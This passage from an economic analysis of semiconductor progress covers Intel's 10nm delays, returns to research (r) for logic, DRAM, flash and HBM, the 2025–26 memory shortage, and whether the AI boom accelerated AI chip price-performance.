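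At the same time, Intel replaced copper with cobalt in the thinnest wires, because very thin copper wires conduct poorly and wear out sooner. It also moved the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves area but leaves less room for misalignment. Krzanich's explanation focused on patterning, so it is unclear how much these two changes contributed to the delay.

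### How small losses multiply

Extra passes reduce yield sharply because their losses compound. Suppose, as an invented example, that an older process has 20 critical layers, each layer needs one pass, and each pass leaves 99 percent of the chips undamaged. The yield is 0.99 to the 20th power, or 82 percent. If a new process needs five passes per layer, the 100 passes reduce the yield to 37 percent. To get back to 82 percent, engineers would have to cut the loss per pass from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

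Low yield can cancel most of the gain from higher density. If the new process fits 2.7 times as many transistors on a wafer but its yield is 37 percent instead of 82, the number of transistors in working chips rises only 1.2-fold. The extra passes also make each wafer more expensive, and if the cost per wafer rises by more than about a fifth, each working transistor costs more than it did on the old process.

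Multiple patterning slows the research too. AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* notes that it lengthens the manufacturing cycle, so engineers wait longer to find out whether a change worked. If a wafer takes three months to process instead of two, they can run four successive tests a year instead of six.

### What did the research money buy?

Intel spent far more on research than TSMC throughout the delays. The table gives rounded figures from the companies' accounts.

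| Year | Intel's research spending | Intel's leading process | TSMC's research spending | TSMC's leading process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11.5 billion dollars | 14nm | 1.9 billion dollars | 20nm |
| 2018 | 13.5 billion | 14nm, with a few 10nm chips | 2.8 billion | 7nm |
| 2020 | 13.6 billion | 10nm | 3.7 billion | 5nm |
| 2025 | 13.8 billion | 18A | about 8 billion | 2nm |

Between 2014 and 2020, Intel spent about 90 billion dollars on research and development and TSMC about 18 billion. Intel's budget also covered processor design, modems, memory and self-driving cars, so the difference doesn't mean that TSMC's researchers were five times as productive.

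Intel's researchers also improved performance in ways that density doesn't measure. Krzanich said in 2018 that improvements to the 14nm process and to chip designs had raised performance by more than 70 percent since the first 14nm products. That is about 15 percent a year over roughly three and a half years, during which the density of Intel's volume products hardly changed.

### Was the frontier too hard, or did Intel choose badly?

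Advancing the frontier may have become harder for every manufacturer, with Intel the first of the leaders to fall behind. Intel was already missing its two-year schedule before 10nm, and CRN's *Moore's Law Delay* quotes Krzanich in 2015 as saying that lithography was getting more difficult with each shrink. GlobalFoundries, another large manufacturer, gave up on 7nm in 2018 for financial reasons. Apart from Chinese efforts, that left only Intel, TSMC and Samsung developing the most advanced nodes for processors.

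But TSMC's first 7nm process also did not use EUV, and it was entering high-volume production in April 2018, when Intel announced its last 10nm delay. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* describes TSMC's 7nm as not entirely on par with Intel's 10nm. The gap was small, though. Intel gave a density of about 100 million transistors per square millimetre for 10nm, and the usual estimates for TSMC's 7nm are a little over 90 million. Samsung reached a similar density at 7nm soon afterwards, using EUV.

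TSMC and Samsung reached a similar transistor density in smaller steps. Samsung was already making its second generation of 10nm chips by April 2018 and had qualified an 8nm process, according to Engadget (2018). Two successive 1.64-fold increases, each well within Krzanich's range for other manufacturers, produce the same 2.7-fold gain that Intel attempted at once. Engineers who take two steps can also apply what they learn from the first to the second.

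The 7nm delay is further evidence of a problem specific to Intel. In 2018 Krzanich expected 7nm to go better because it would use EUV and return to a 2.4-fold target. Those changes addressed both causes he had given for the 10nm trouble, but the yield fell a year behind anyway. TSMC began volume production at 5nm, also with EUV, the same year Intel announced the delay.

Bad choices at Intel therefore explain most of the delay up to 2020. Rising difficulty also contributed by worsening the effects of those choices, since a slightly overambitious target is easier to correct when a process needs only one pass per layer.

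### What the delays imply for r

The value of r for a single company depends heavily on when the measurement stops. For Intel, a measurement that stops in 2018 gives an r close to zero, because the company had made almost no progress in density since 2014.

A longer period gives a more sensible answer, but the usual shortcut of dividing progress by the growth of annual research effort doesn't work. Intel's research spending rose by only 18 percent between 2014 and 2020, roughly as much as graduate pay, so its research effort was almost flat. Dividing any progress by near-zero growth gives a very large r, even though Intel was missing its targets.

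Using cumulative effort avoids this problem. Suppose that all of Intel's research up to 2014 equaled ten years of work at the 2014 rate. By 2020 the total was 60 percent higher, or 0.68 doublings. Density rose 2.7-fold, or 1.43 doublings, so r is 2.1. If 10nm had arrived on time and 7nm two and a half years later, density would have risen 6.5-fold and r would be 4.0, so the delays cut Intel's r by about half.

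For the industry, the relevant output is the densest process that any company has in volume production, which was Intel's 14nm in 2014 and TSMC's 5nm in 2020. TSMC's 7nm was about 2.4 times as dense as Intel's 14nm, and TSMC put the gain in logic density from 7nm to 5nm at 1.8-fold. Together, these gains amount to growth of about 25 percent a year, the same as the growth in transistors per area between the two Intel processors of 1971 and 2014. Dividing this rate by Davidson's 5.4 percent growth in the industry's cumulative research gives an r of about 4.6.

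The evidence up to 2020 favours the industry estimate of 4.6 over the estimate of 2.1 for Intel. The higher value is the better guide to how hard the problems were if Intel's delays came mostly from its own bad choices. The lower value would be an early sign of where the industry was heading if progress at the frontier had become harder for everyone. The earlier Intel-only estimate, based on a 347-fold rise in effort, is also low, but because it reflects Intel's rapid growth as a young company.

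An industry estimate should still include the money Intel spent on 10nm. Nobody knew in 2014 which company would succeed, and counting only TSMC's research would leave out the cost of failed attempts. Some of Intel's work was also useful later. When an analyst suggested skipping 10nm, Krzanich refused, partly because its lessons would carry over to 7nm.

### Intel and TSMC in late 2026

Intel has since partly caught up. Its 18A process, two generations after Intel 4, reached high-volume manufacturing in Arizona and Oregon by the end of 2025. That year Intel cut its research spending from $16.5 billion to $13.8 billion, partly because it sold control of its subsidiary Altera. An improved version of the process, 18A-P, entered risk production, the small-batch stage before mass production, in June 2026. In November Intel announced what it called its first outside customer for 18A, although the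 Japanese designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

Intel's current chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put the yield of 18A at 70 percent in November, but Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that Tan didn't say how Intel measured it. Yield depends heavily on chip size. If defects fall at random and 70 percent of chips of 100 square millimetres work, only 6 percent of chips of 800 square millimetres, about the size of a large AI chip, would be free of defects. Designers can rescue many of the others by switching off the damaged parts.

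TSMC began volume production at 2nm in late 2025. The process supplied 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third (蘇, 2026, *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因*). TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7 to 66.4 percent between those quarters, mainly because of the cost of expanding 2nm production. Even a successful new node is expensive at first, but TSMC could easily absorb the cost.

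Intel and TSMC both plan their next generation for 2028, but they have chosen different equipment. Intel already makes some 18A laptop processors with High-NA EUV machines, which have wider-angle optics and can print finer lines in one pass (Intel, 2026). According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, TSMC won't adopt these machines until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough. High-NA could let Intel avoid the multiple patterning that caused so much trouble at 10nm. Intel's next process, 14A, is going well so far. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes the finance chief as saying that Intel had not seen such performance since 22nm, several generations ago.

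TSMC's progress in density has also slowed sharply, which is harder to blame on bad management than Intel's delays are. TSMC's 2nm process came three years after its first 3nm process, and the company promised only about 15 percent more density than its improved 3nm version, or about 5 percent growth a year. Even if cumulative research grew by only 5.4 percent a year, r for density would be about 0.9.

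Density understates the improvement from 2nm, because TSMC also promised 25 to 30 percent lower power use at the same speed. By that measure, progress was 10 to 12 percent a year, and r is about 2. Neither figure includes the work of chip designers, who can improve AI chips without a new process. But for the manufacturing process alone, returns at the leading node now look much lower than the historical value of 5.

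## Do logic, DRAM, flash and high-bandwidth memory show the same returns?

The returns differ. Recent progress in flash memory implies an r of roughly 2 to 5. Progress in the density of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, implies only about 1, and the memory cells inside processors have almost stopped shrinking. Logic, the transistors that do the calculating, is somewhere in between. An AI chip needs memory as well as arithmetic, so an r based on arithmetic alone overstates how fast the whole system improves.

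### What limits shrinking

In logic, shorter transistors leak more current when they are off, and thinner wires conduct less well. Designers have partly got around these problems by building each transistor with fewer fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry its current. Logic circuits then take up less space even if their lines hardly get finer. In *The Memory Wall*, Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) put recent density gains at 30 to 40 percent every two years. Cost per transistor has improved less. SemiAnalysis estimated that one version of TSMC's 3nm technology offered about 56 percent more density than 5nm at about 35 percent higher cost. A dollar therefore bought only about 15 percent more transistors, the smallest gain from a major process in over 50 years.

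SRAM is the fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the logic. Each cell stores one bit in six transistors that must stay balanced, and small random differences between tiny transistors can upset that balance. Designers can't remove fins from these cells as they do in logic, which is why SRAM has lagged behind logic since about 2018, according to TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in TSMC's second 3nm process covers 0.021 square micrometres, the same as at 5nm.

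Sources disagree about whether the cell shrank at 2nm. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.0175 square micrometres. LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives an unchanged 0.021, from TSMC's presentation of the design, and attributes a 10 percent gain in SRAM density to smaller surrounding circuits. The gain is closer to 20 percent against the second 3nm process, but either gain is very small for the five years since 5nm.

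Whole chips contain both logic and SRAM, so their density improves more slowly than that of logic alone. TSMC's figures for a typical mix of circuits show a 30 percent density gain from 5nm to 3nm and another 15 percent from 3nm to 2nm, or about 7 percent a year.

DRAM has a different problem. Each cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as a small electric charge. To read the bit, the chip releases the charge into a long wire that many cells share, which weakens the signal about fivefold, so engineers can't let the charge get much smaller. When they make the capacitor narrower, they also have to make it taller to keep the same surface area. According to Patel and colleagues, capacitors are now about 1,000 nanometres tall and tens of nanometres wide, and the deep, straight holes they are built in are extremely hard to make. EUV lithography didn't help much because printing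 the pattern was only part of the difficulty.

DRAM used to improve as fast as anything in the industry. According to New Electronics, a 256-megabit chip from 1998 held about a thousand times as many bits as a 256-kilobit chip from 1982 on a little over four times the area, so density rose by about 35 percent a year. Patel and colleagues find that density only doubled in the decade to 2024, which is 7 percent a year. Ma and Patterson (2026) also find a slowdown in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They expect a fourfold increase in capacity per chip from the 2014 level to take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold increases took three to six.

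The blog of ALLPCB, a circuit-board company, reports by contrast that the density of DRAM prototypes grew at a steady 23 percent a year from 1999 to 2023. But prototypes at conferences don't have to be cheap enough to sell, and a single trend line over 24 years can hide a slowdown near the end.

The decline in DRAM prices also slowed. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 36 percent a year between 1957 and 2018, but by only 12 to 15 percent a year from 2010.

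### Why flash makers could stack their cells

Flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its data without power. A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons. As cells on flat chips shrank, they trapped fewer electrons and interfered more with neighbouring cells, until further shrinking made them unreliable.

Flash manufacturers began stacking cells vertically so that density could rise without finer lines. They deposit a tall stack of alternating layers, etch holes through all of it, and line each hole with a film that traps charge. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer, so one patterning step creates cells on hundreds of levels.

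The first stacked flash had 24 layers, and by 2021 products had at least 176, according to PatSnap. Samsung presented a chip with more than 400 layers in 2025. Wccftech's *Samsung bonds two 450-layer NAND cells into one chip* reports that the company aims for about 1,000 around 2030. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* cites a recent flash design that stores 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. That is about 86 times as much as a leading DRAM process of 2023.

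Stacking is getting harder as well. Very deep holes are difficult to etch, so Samsung plans to make two stacks of about 450 layers and bond them together. Each stack needs its own processing, which reduces the saving per bit. Manufacturers also raised capacity by storing more bits in each cell, but this method is nearly exhausted. A four-bit cell needs 16 distinct levels of charge, and a fifth bit would double that to 32 for only 25 percent more capacity.

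DRAM makers can't easily copy this design because of the capacitor. In a stack of thin layers, the capacitor would have to lie on its side, where it takes up far more area than it does upright, so a chip would need many layers just to match today's density. Semiconductor Engineering's *Will Monolithic 3D DRAM Happen?* describes such designs as a possible route, but nobody sells them yet.

A more modest step is to stand the transistor upright underneath the capacitor, which makes the cell a third smaller. At most 50% more cells would then fit in the same area. That gain equals about six years of progress at the recent rate, and DRAM makers can make this change only once.

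### How HBM buys bandwidth

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking chips of ordinary DRAM cells and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. Because the stack sits close to the processor, it can have far more connections than a normal memory module.

According to Ma and Patterson's figures, the bandwidth of a high-bandwidth memory stack rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, from 128 to 2,048 gigabytes per second, or 21 percent a year. Engineers made each connection eight times as fast and doubled the number of connections. Capacity also rose 16-fold, because stacks grew from four chips to 16 and each chip held four times as much data.

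HBM costs much more per bit than ordinary DRAM, though. The vertical wires take up so much room that an HBM chip is about twice the size of a standard one with the same capacity, and manufacturers lose more chips when they assemble the stacks. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), a wafer yields three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM. This ratio rises with every generation. An increase from three to four would cancel about four years of growth in DRAM density.

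HBM and DDR4 prices diverged even before the worst of the shortage. The price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, according to Ma and Patterson. The price per gigabyte of DDR4, an older DRAM standard, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

Bandwidth may have more room to improve than density. Patel and colleagues estimate that the connections out of an HBM chip carry only a sixteenth of the data that its cells could supply. The capacitor doesn't cause this gap, so better interfaces could raise bandwidth even if DRAM cells stopped shrinking.

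### Estimates of r for each technology

Nobody publishes research spending separately for DRAM, flash and HBM. Micron, for example, reports one research budget that covers both its new DRAM and flash processes. Toolmakers sell to both logic and memory factories, and HBM relies on the same cell research as the rest of DRAM. As a result, r for each memory type can only be given as a range. The ranges in the table come from assuming that research effort on each technology grew by 5 to 10 percent a year, which covers most of the industry-wide estimates. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

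| Output metric | Period | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, transistors per area | 1971–2014 | 25% | 2.5–5 |
| Logic, transistors per area | Early 2020s | 13–17% | 1.3–3.4 |
| Logic, transistors per dollar | 5nm to 3nm | 6% | 0.6–1.2 |
| SRAM, bits per area | 2020–2025 | 2–3% | 0.2–0.6 |
| DRAM, bits per area | 1982–1998 | 35% | 3.5–7 |
| DRAM, bits per area | 2014–2024 | 7% | 0.7–1.4 |
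| DRAM, bits per dollar | 1957–2018 | 45% | 4.5–9 |
| DRAM, bits per dollar | From 2010 | 13–16% | 1.3–3.3 |
| Flash, capacity | Recent | 23% | 2.3–4.6 |
| HBM, bandwidth per stack | 2013–2026 | 21% | 2.1–4.3 |
| HBM, bandwidth per dollar | 2023–2025 | −15% | Below 0 |

The flash row uses Ma and Patterson's estimate that capacity doubles every three years. It has no matching cost estimate because, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* notes, flash lacks a long price record like DRAM's.

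The fall in r for DRAM is too large to be explained by errors in the assumed research growth. Research budgets across the industry grew faster in the 1980s than recently, so the low end of the range for r suits the early period and the high end suits the later one. Even with those values, r for density fell from 3.5 to 1.4. It would have stayed at 3.5 only if research on DRAM had grown by as little as 2 percent a year over the last decade.

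TSMC makes little besides logic chips, so its research spending allows a rough separate estimate for logic. That spending slightly more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. If pay rose by 4 percent a year, research effort grew by about 11 or 12 percent a year. Dividing the recent growth in logic density by the growth in effort gives an r of 1.1 to 1.5, and using whole-chip density instead gives about 0.6. Both estimates are probably too low, since some of the money went on processes that TSMC hasn't released yet. They also leave out research by the toolmakers.

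HBM can have a negative r even if research improved it, because buyers were willing to pay for taller, faster stacks and the price includes the sellers' profit.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices then rose so much that we can learn almost nothing about technology from them. DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high. Taken at face value, that year would give an r of about −22. Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost Comparison* reports that flash prices rose by around 280 percent.

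Micron's accounts let us separate price from production cost. In the quarter that ended in late 2025, it had revenue of 13.6 billion dollars and a gross margin of 56.8 percent, so production cost about 5.9 billion. Three quarters later, revenue was 54.2 billion and the margin was 87 percent, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), so production cost about 7 billion. Revenue had quadrupled, but production costs had risen by only a fifth, even though the later quarter had an extra week. Micron had planned to ship about 20 percent more bits in 2026, so its cost per bit probably changed little.

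The shortage came mainly from demand for AI servers, and HBM made it worse by using up many wafers. But slow technical progress made the shortage harder to end. When density grew by 35 percent a year, memory makers could supply many more bits from the same factories by moving to a new process. Now that density grows by 7 percent a year, they need new buildings, which take years to complete.

The research firm TrendForce expects DRAM price growth to slow but not reverse soon, from 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 to between 0 and 5 percent a quarter in the second half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Memory takes up much of the money spent on AI hardware. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash account for 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will reach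 68 percent in 2027.

### When memory holds back arithmetic

Suppose an AI system starts with just enough arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth for its work. Arithmetic capacity (A) then grows by 40 percent a year and bandwidth (B) by 20 percent, with both starting at 1.

If the system needs the two in fixed proportion, its performance is whichever is lower:

$$P = \min(A, B)$$

Under strict complementarity, performance grows by 20 percent a year and the extra arithmetic is wasted. After ten years, nearly four fifths of the arithmetic capacity is idle.

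Under partial complementarity, faster arithmetic still helps somewhat. Imagine that the system spends half its time calculating and half moving data, one after the other. Faster arithmetic shortens only the first half, so performance is

$$P = \frac{2}{1/A + 1/B}$$

In economists' terms, this is an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in year 10 |
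|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.40 | 5.4 | 28.9 | 40% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.20 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 20% |
| System, strict | 1.20 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 20% |
| System, partial | 1.29 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 24% |

In the partial system, growth starts at 29 percent a year and falls towards 20 percent as the system spends more of its time waiting for memory. Its performance can never improve by more than twice the improvement in bandwidth, however fast the arithmetic gets. If research effort grows by 6.8 percent a year, r is 4.9 for arithmetic, 2.7 for the strict system, and an average of 3.4 over the ten years for the partial system.

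The gap in real chips is wider than in this example. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Per dollar of purchase price, 16-bit arithmetic improved by 41 percent a year and memory bandwidth by only 8 percent. At the same growth in research effort, r is 5 for arithmetic and 1.1 for bandwidth. Under partial complementarity, a system that started balanced would have an r of about 2 over ten years. Connections between chips may be a further constraint. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) finds that over 20 years peak arithmetic rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and bandwidth between chips only 30-fold.

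Designers have responded by spending more of each chip's budget on memory. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. This spending helps keep the chip's arithmetic units supplied with data, but it also makes the chip's cost depend more on the price of memory. With memory at 63 percent, a dollar of components would buy only 1.6 times as much even if logic, packaging and other parts were free.

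Software can also reduce the need for bandwidth by having a server process many requests together, so that it loads the model's weights once for all of them. Ma and Patterson suggest keeping the weights in stacks of flash, which could hold about ten times as much data as HBM and read it at similar speeds. Flash is slow to respond and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit weights that rarely change but not the data a model updates with every token.

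How much the slow progress in memory would hold back AI researchers depends on their work. Training a model or reading a long document processes many tokens together and is limited mostly by arithmetic, so an r near 5 may be roughly right. Writing a long chain of reasoning produces one token at a time, so the r for bandwidth is the better guide unless many chains run on the same chip.

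## Did the AI boom after 2022 speed up AI hardware?

The boom has probably not sped up AI hardware by much so far. Between 2023 and 2025 the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 percent a year, compared with about 32 percent for GPUs before the boom, but most of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic and the unusually high price of Nvidia's H100 in 2023. An r of 5 for the whole industry is consistent with this outcome, because the boom raised sales far more than research, and three years of extra research are small compared with the total from the previous 50 years.

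### Sales grew much faster than research

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from 15 billion dollars in the year to January 2023 to 115 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia (2026) reported 89 billion for the quarter to July 2026 alone. Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's TPUs, sold about 12 billion dollars of AI chips and networking equipment in its 2024 financial year and 20 billion in 2025.

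Research budgets grew much more slowly. The table gives rounded figures from the companies' accounts and lists each Nvidia financial year under the calendar year it mostly covers.

| Company | Research in 2022 | Research in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $7.3 billion | $18.5 billion | 36% |
| Broadcom | $4.9 billion | $11.0 billion | 31% |
| AMD | $5.0 billion | $8.1 billion | 17% |
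| TSMC | NT$163 billion | NT$246 billion | 15% |
| ASML | €3.3 billion | €4.7 billion | 13% |
| Micron | $3.1 billion | $3.8 billion | 7% |
| Intel | $17.5 billion | $13.8 billion | −8% |

Much of Broadcom's increase came from buying the software company VMware in 2023, so it is weak evidence about chip research. Nvidia's research budget more than doubled in two years but fell from 14 percent of revenue to 9 percent, according to its financial statements. In the three months to April 2026, Nvidia spent 6.3 billion dollars on research, 58 percent more than a year earlier, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*.

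Converted to dollars, these seven companies spent about 47 billion on research in 2022 and 68 billion in 2025. If the whole industry spent 80 billion in 2022, as in the *Takeoff speeds report*, and the other companies' research grew by 6 percent a year, the total reached about 108 billion in 2025. That is about 7 percent growth a year after inflation, compared with about 4 percent between 2000 and 2020. So the boom did speed up chip research, but total spending grew much more slowly than Nvidia's budget.

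### How much better did the chips get?

The table compares chips on 16-bit arithmetic only. The prices are Epoch AI's central estimates of what buyers paid or, for TPUs, what Google paid Broadcom. The A100 and H100 prices are for 2023.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per second | Price | Operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | $12,000 | 25 billion |
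| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 990 trillion | $31,000 | 32 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 trillion | $37,000 | 67 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 trillion | $43,000 | 58 billion |
| TPU v4 | 2022 | 275 trillion | $3,400 | 81 billion |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 197 trillion | $2,700 | 73 billion |
| TPU v6e | 2024 | 918 trillion | $4,100 | 224 billion |
| TPU v7 | 2025 | 2,300 trillion | $12,000 | 192 billion |

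Progress came in jumps for both companies, and neither company's newest chip in the table is its best value. The GB300 costs more than the GB200 and is no faster at 16-bit arithmetic, though it is 1.5 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic.

This matters for the 49 percent figure even though Epoch AI corrects for number formats. The GB300's 4-bit rate is six times its 16-bit rate, rather than four times, so it still scores 1.5 times as high as the GB200. Only buyers who can use 4-bit numbers benefit from the higher 4-bit rate.

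The other distortion comes from the price of the H100, which was scarce in 2023. According to Epoch AI, its price fell from 30,000 dollars in 2023 to 26,000 in 2025. The GB200 that replaced it offered more than twice the value for money of an H100 at the early 2023 price, but only 1.8 times that of an H100 at the 2025 price. A series that starts during a shortage counts the later fall in prices as hardware progress.

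Refitting Epoch AI's trend to its published quarterly data shows how much each choice matters:

| Chips and prices used | Annual growth, 2023–2025 | Continuous growth |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, Epoch AI's method | 49% | 40% |
| Only the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 | 51% | 41% |
| Same four, GB300 rated on 16-bit work | 38% | 32% |
| Same, with the H100 at its 2025 price throughout | 27% | 24% |

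The rate in the third row is close to the 37 percent a year that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues take from Epoch AI as the current rate of hardware progress. The rate in the last row is lower than the rate for GPUs before the boom.

That earlier rate is also uncertain. The 32 percent includes many GPUs built for games, and AI chips alone improved faster. Epoch AI's figures imply that the H100, at its early 2023 price, offered about 13 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, a continuously compounded growth rate of 38 percent a year. Even the unadjusted figure shows almost no acceleration compared with that rate. However, the 38 percent includes a one-time gain, because the P100 lacked the matrix-multiplication circuits that Nvidia introduced a year later.

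Two broader measures also show no break in the trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and that Blackwell continues the pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 while hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 32 percent more performance each year.

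Improvement in energy efficiency has, if anything, slowed. The H100 does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit computation per watt as the A100, and the GB200 does about 1.5 times as much as the H100. Those gains are 28 and 21 percent a year, both below the long-run trend of 40 percent for leading chips. The GB300 is slightly less efficient than the GB200 because it draws more power for the same 16-bit rate.

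### Which price?

The estimated improvement in performance per dollar from the A100 to the H100 depends on whether it is based on list prices, rental prices or production costs. Nvidia listed a server with eight A100s at $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis estimated a comparable H100 server at about $34,000 per chip in 2023. Performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold based on these server prices, but less than 1.3-fold based on the prices of the chips alone.

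Rental prices are an even worse measure of technology, because they depend on what customers can earn with a chip. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel discussed why an H100 is worth more today than three years ago. The chip hasn't changed. If its hourly rent stays the same for three years, a renter who keeps using H100s sees no progress, however much better the newer chips are.

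Production cost is the measure closest to what matters for the chip-technology loop, but changes in it may not show up in prices because Nvidia's profit margin can absorb them. Suppose a chip costs 6,000 dollars to make and sells for 30,000. If engineers halve the cost and Nvidia keeps the price the same, the margin rises from 80 to 90 percent and a price series shows no change. Something like this may be happening on a small scale with the B200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes about 1,000 dollars of the cost to packages that failed in assembly, a loss that has since shrunk. If that loss fell to 420 dollars, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the chip would cost 9 percent less to make.

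Nvidia's overall gross margin rose from 65 percent in the year to January 2022 to 75 percent in the year to January 2025, so customers went from paying 2.9 dollars to 4 dollars for each dollar of production cost. This increase could have hidden up to a 1.4-fold improvement, although part of it came from Nvidia selling fewer gaming chips and more AI chips.

Since then the margin has barely changed overall. It fell to 71.1 percent the following year. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) attributes the fall to the switch to Blackwell systems and to a charge for H20 chips, which Nvidia had made for China and could no longer export there without a licence. By the quarter to July 2026 the margin was back at 75 percent, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. Higher margins can therefore help explain why the H100 looked like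 such poor value, but not why progress since 2023 wasn't faster.

Margins may even have made recent progress in individual chips look better than it was. SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on the H100 above 85 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million chips of that generation for 100 billion dollars, or 25,000 each, so an H100 cost less than 3,750 to make. The B200 does 2.3 times as much 16-bit work and costs about 1.7 times as much to make. Performance per dollar of production cost therefore rose by a third at most in two years, while performance per dollar of selling price rose by about 60 percent. The two cost estimates come from different analysts, so the comparison is rough. But the component spending discussed in an earlier section also suggests a gain of about a third in a single year of the switch to Blackwell.

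Google's chips show a similar pattern. Their 16-bit performance per dollar of production cost rose 2.2-fold from the TPU v4 to the v7, based on the middle of Epoch AI's cost ranges. Google previewed the two chips three and a half years apart, which implies a continuous growth rate of 22 percent a year.

### What an r of 5 predicts

With λ = 1 and cumulative research C, the idea production function implies that

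$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,\frac{S}{C}$$

Chips improve at a rate of r × S/C, where S is this year's research and C is all research so far. If the industry doubled its annual research overnight, chips would immediately start improving twice as fast. But if annual research only started to grow faster, S/C would rise gradually over many years, and so would the rate of improvement.

If research grew 17 percent a year, as in the boom described in the *Takeoff speeds report*, chip progress would take more than ten years to reach its new pace. The growth rate of cumulative research would rise from 5.4 percent a year to 7.4 percent after three years and 12.2 percent after ten.

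The real boom was milder than that for the industry as a whole. If cumulative research was growing by 5.4 percent a year in 2022, the total was about $1,480 billion. Over the next three years the industry added roughly $276 billion at 2022 prices. Without the boom, with annual research growing by 4 percent, it would have added $260 billion. The extra $16 billion made the total less than 1 percent larger, so with r = 5 the chips of 2025 should be only about 5 percent better than without the boom.

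The result is very different if we count only Nvidia's research. The company had spent roughly 37 billion dollars on research up to January 2023, and it spent another 40 billion in the next three years. After inflation, its cumulative spending rose about 1.9-fold over those three years, or 21 percent a year. With r = 5, performance per dollar should have risen 22-fold over the same period.

| | Continuous growth per year |
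|---|---|
| Predicted from the whole industry's research, r = 5 | 29% |
| Predicted from Nvidia's research, r = 5 | 104% |
| Predicted from Nvidia's research, r = 2 | 41% |
| Observed, Epoch AI's method | 40% |
| Observed, Nvidia's chips on 16-bit work | 32% |
| Observed, same with the H100 at its 2025 price | 24% |

For Nvidia's research alone, the pre-boom r of about 2 predicts the unadjusted trend almost exactly, while an r of 5 clearly doesn't apply.

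The boom therefore doesn't show which research to count. The whole-industry version predicts almost no acceleration, the Nvidia version predicts a rise from 28 to 41 percent, and the observed range of 24 to 40 percent covers nearly all of the difference between the two predictions. Epoch AI's own 90 percent interval, 31 to 51 percent in continuous terms, fits the Nvidia version better. The adjusted figures are closer to the industry version, and they seem more trustworthy because the H100 shortage and the GB300's 4-bit rate are known distortions.

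### Why didn't a bigger boom produce better chips?

Most of the new money bought more chips. According to Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. The pattern continued in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter as in the second, mostly because it shipped about 65 percent more chips.

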